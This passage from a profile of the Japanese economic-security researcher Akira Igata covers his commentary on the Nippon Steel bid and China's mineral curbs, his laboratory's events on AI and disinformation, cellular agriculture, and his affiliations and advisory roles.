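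Ten days after the radio programme, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow, listed an interview he had given to NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. CNAS's *Trump 2.0 and Security in Asia* (2024) describes the interview as a discussion of what "America First" would mean for trade, defence and diplomacy in Asia, but does not report his answers.

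His CNAS profile also lists, under his name, a December 2024 article about Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion bid for U.S. Steel. The article is a Bloomberg news story, and the version that The Edge Malaysia (2024) published does not quote him. The difficulty of telling security from protectionism, which he had raised about the Diet's bill two years earlier, also arose with this bid. Although Nippon Steel comes from an allied country, the American committee that reviews foreign investment objected that steel from the company's cheaper Indian mills might replace American production, and politicians of both parties opposed the sale. President Biden was preparing to block it when the article appeared. The Trump administration approved it in June 2025, in return for $11 billion of new investment by 2028 and a "golden share" that gives the US government a role in the company's governance, according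 to a chronology by USALI, the US-Asia Law Institute. Neither security nor protectionism alone easily explains this outcome, since Washington allowed Japanese ownership but insisted on a formal hold over the company.

China's pressure on Japan since late 2025 is the most direct test so far of the subjects Igata works on. Besides the measures that followed Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, China restricted exports of certain minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the curbs had halted supplies of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets and were hurting Japanese industries, including carmakers. Japan was expanding recycling and had joined a G7 pledge to rely less on single countries for rare earths by 2030. However, recycling can meet only part of manufacturers' needs, and the 2030 target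 does little to relieve current magnet shortages.

Igata's laboratory had addressed this problem in a seminar with the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, on critical minerals and cooperation among Japan, the United States and South Korea. The invitation to the Icelandic symposium also mentioned economic coercion as a reason to find more than one source of supply. Both fit what he and Glosserman had urged in 2021. His CNAS profile lists no comment on the mineral curbs, though one item concerns Japan's warnings to its citizens in China that they risked arrest for spying.

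### AI and disinformation

The laboratory counts AI among its strategic technologies, along with semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. Of the 39 events listed on the University of Tokyo's *IGATA Akira* page, seven have AI in the title. They cover topics such as AI safety standards and American and Japanese views of the risks from frontier AI (the most capable models). The laboratory also held a seminar with OpenAI's head of intelligence and investigations on how governments and companies can counter the misuse of generative AI, and worked with RAND to run an AI policy simulation for young professionals.

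These events show which topics the laboratory considers worth discussing, but not its opinions on them. Igata's university profiles do not list AI safety or AI governance among his specialties or research topics. The closest topic they list is disinformation. He studies how to identify, respond to and deter influence operations that use new technologies.

The laboratory's invitation to high-school students suggests one link between disinformation and supply chains, which is that governments have to gather reliable information about other countries while generative AI makes false material easier to produce. For instance, a false report that a port had closed could lead a company to pay for a shipping route it did not need.

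A seminar in February 2026 covered East German operations in Japan during the Cold War, which Shogo Akagawa, a journalist at the newspaper Nikkei, has studied using declassified files. The agents cultivated politicians, business people and journalists, and disguised some of their activities as trade. They also obtained semiconductor technology in breach of COCOM, the Western export-control arrangement. They could use the same business contacts to persuade people and to steal technology, so a government that assigned the two problems to separate offices might miss the overlap.

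Deterrence is probably the hardest part of Igata's research on disinformation. A government can threaten to punish the organisers of an influence campaign only if it can show who they are, and they usually try to hide that.

### Meat grown from cells

Cellular agriculture produces meat and other animal products from cells grown in a tank instead of from whole animals. Igata lists it and land-based fish farming as technologies that could improve food security and contribute to growth and sustainability. He is a director of the Japan Association for Cellular Agriculture. His laboratory and the association held a two-day international symposium in November 2025.

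The security argument is that Japan imports much of its food and animal feed, so a blockade or export ban could reduce its meat supply even if its farms were untouched. Domestic factories that grew meat without feed grain would make that less likely. But the cells need nutrients and the tanks need electricity, and Japan imports most of its fuel. If the nutrients also came from abroad, the country would still depend on imports for its meat. The benefit depends on where the inputs come from and on whether the meat becomes cheap enough for people to buy in quantity. Igata's post at the association gives him practical knowledge of the field, but also a stake in its success.

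### Affiliations and advice

Besides Pacific Forum, Igata has ties to the following organisations.

| Organisation | Role |
|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Washington | Adjunct senior fellow |
| Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Canberra | Senior fellow, non-resident |
| National Security College, Australian National University, Canberra | Listed expert |
| European Values Center for Security Policy, Prague | Member of the global advisory board |
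| IPAC, London | Non-executive director |
| Japan Association for Cellular Agriculture | Director |
| Japanese Society for Cultivated Food | Affiliate |
| University of Pennsylvania | Affiliate |

His University of Tokyo profile lists Pennsylvania but not CNAS, although CNAS has a page for him as a fellow. The CNAS post may have ended, or the university's list may be incomplete.

He is a regular commentator on Japanese television and radio. The ANU National Security College names Bloomberg, Reuters, The Wall Street Journal, Le Figaro and Al Jazeera among the foreign media that have quoted him.

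Much less is public about his work as an adviser. The profiles at CNAS, the National Security College and ITIF all include the same statement that he advises "the Japanese government, bureaucracy, and the private sector in various capacities", and none names a ministry, committee or client. His column confirms that he writes policy recommendations, and his laboratory brings Japanese officials together with foreign visitors, but neither fact shows that he has held a formal advisory post in government.

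RCAST describes the laboratory's business partners only by type. Some use big data to map geopolitical risk, some counter disinformation, and some make products using living cells or microbes (biomanufacturing). Such companies may gain customers when governments and firms worry more about economic security. These partnerships are common in applied research and can give a laboratory data it could not collect itself. But without the partners' names or the terms of the agreements, outsiders cannot check whether the laboratory's recommendations would benefit the partners.
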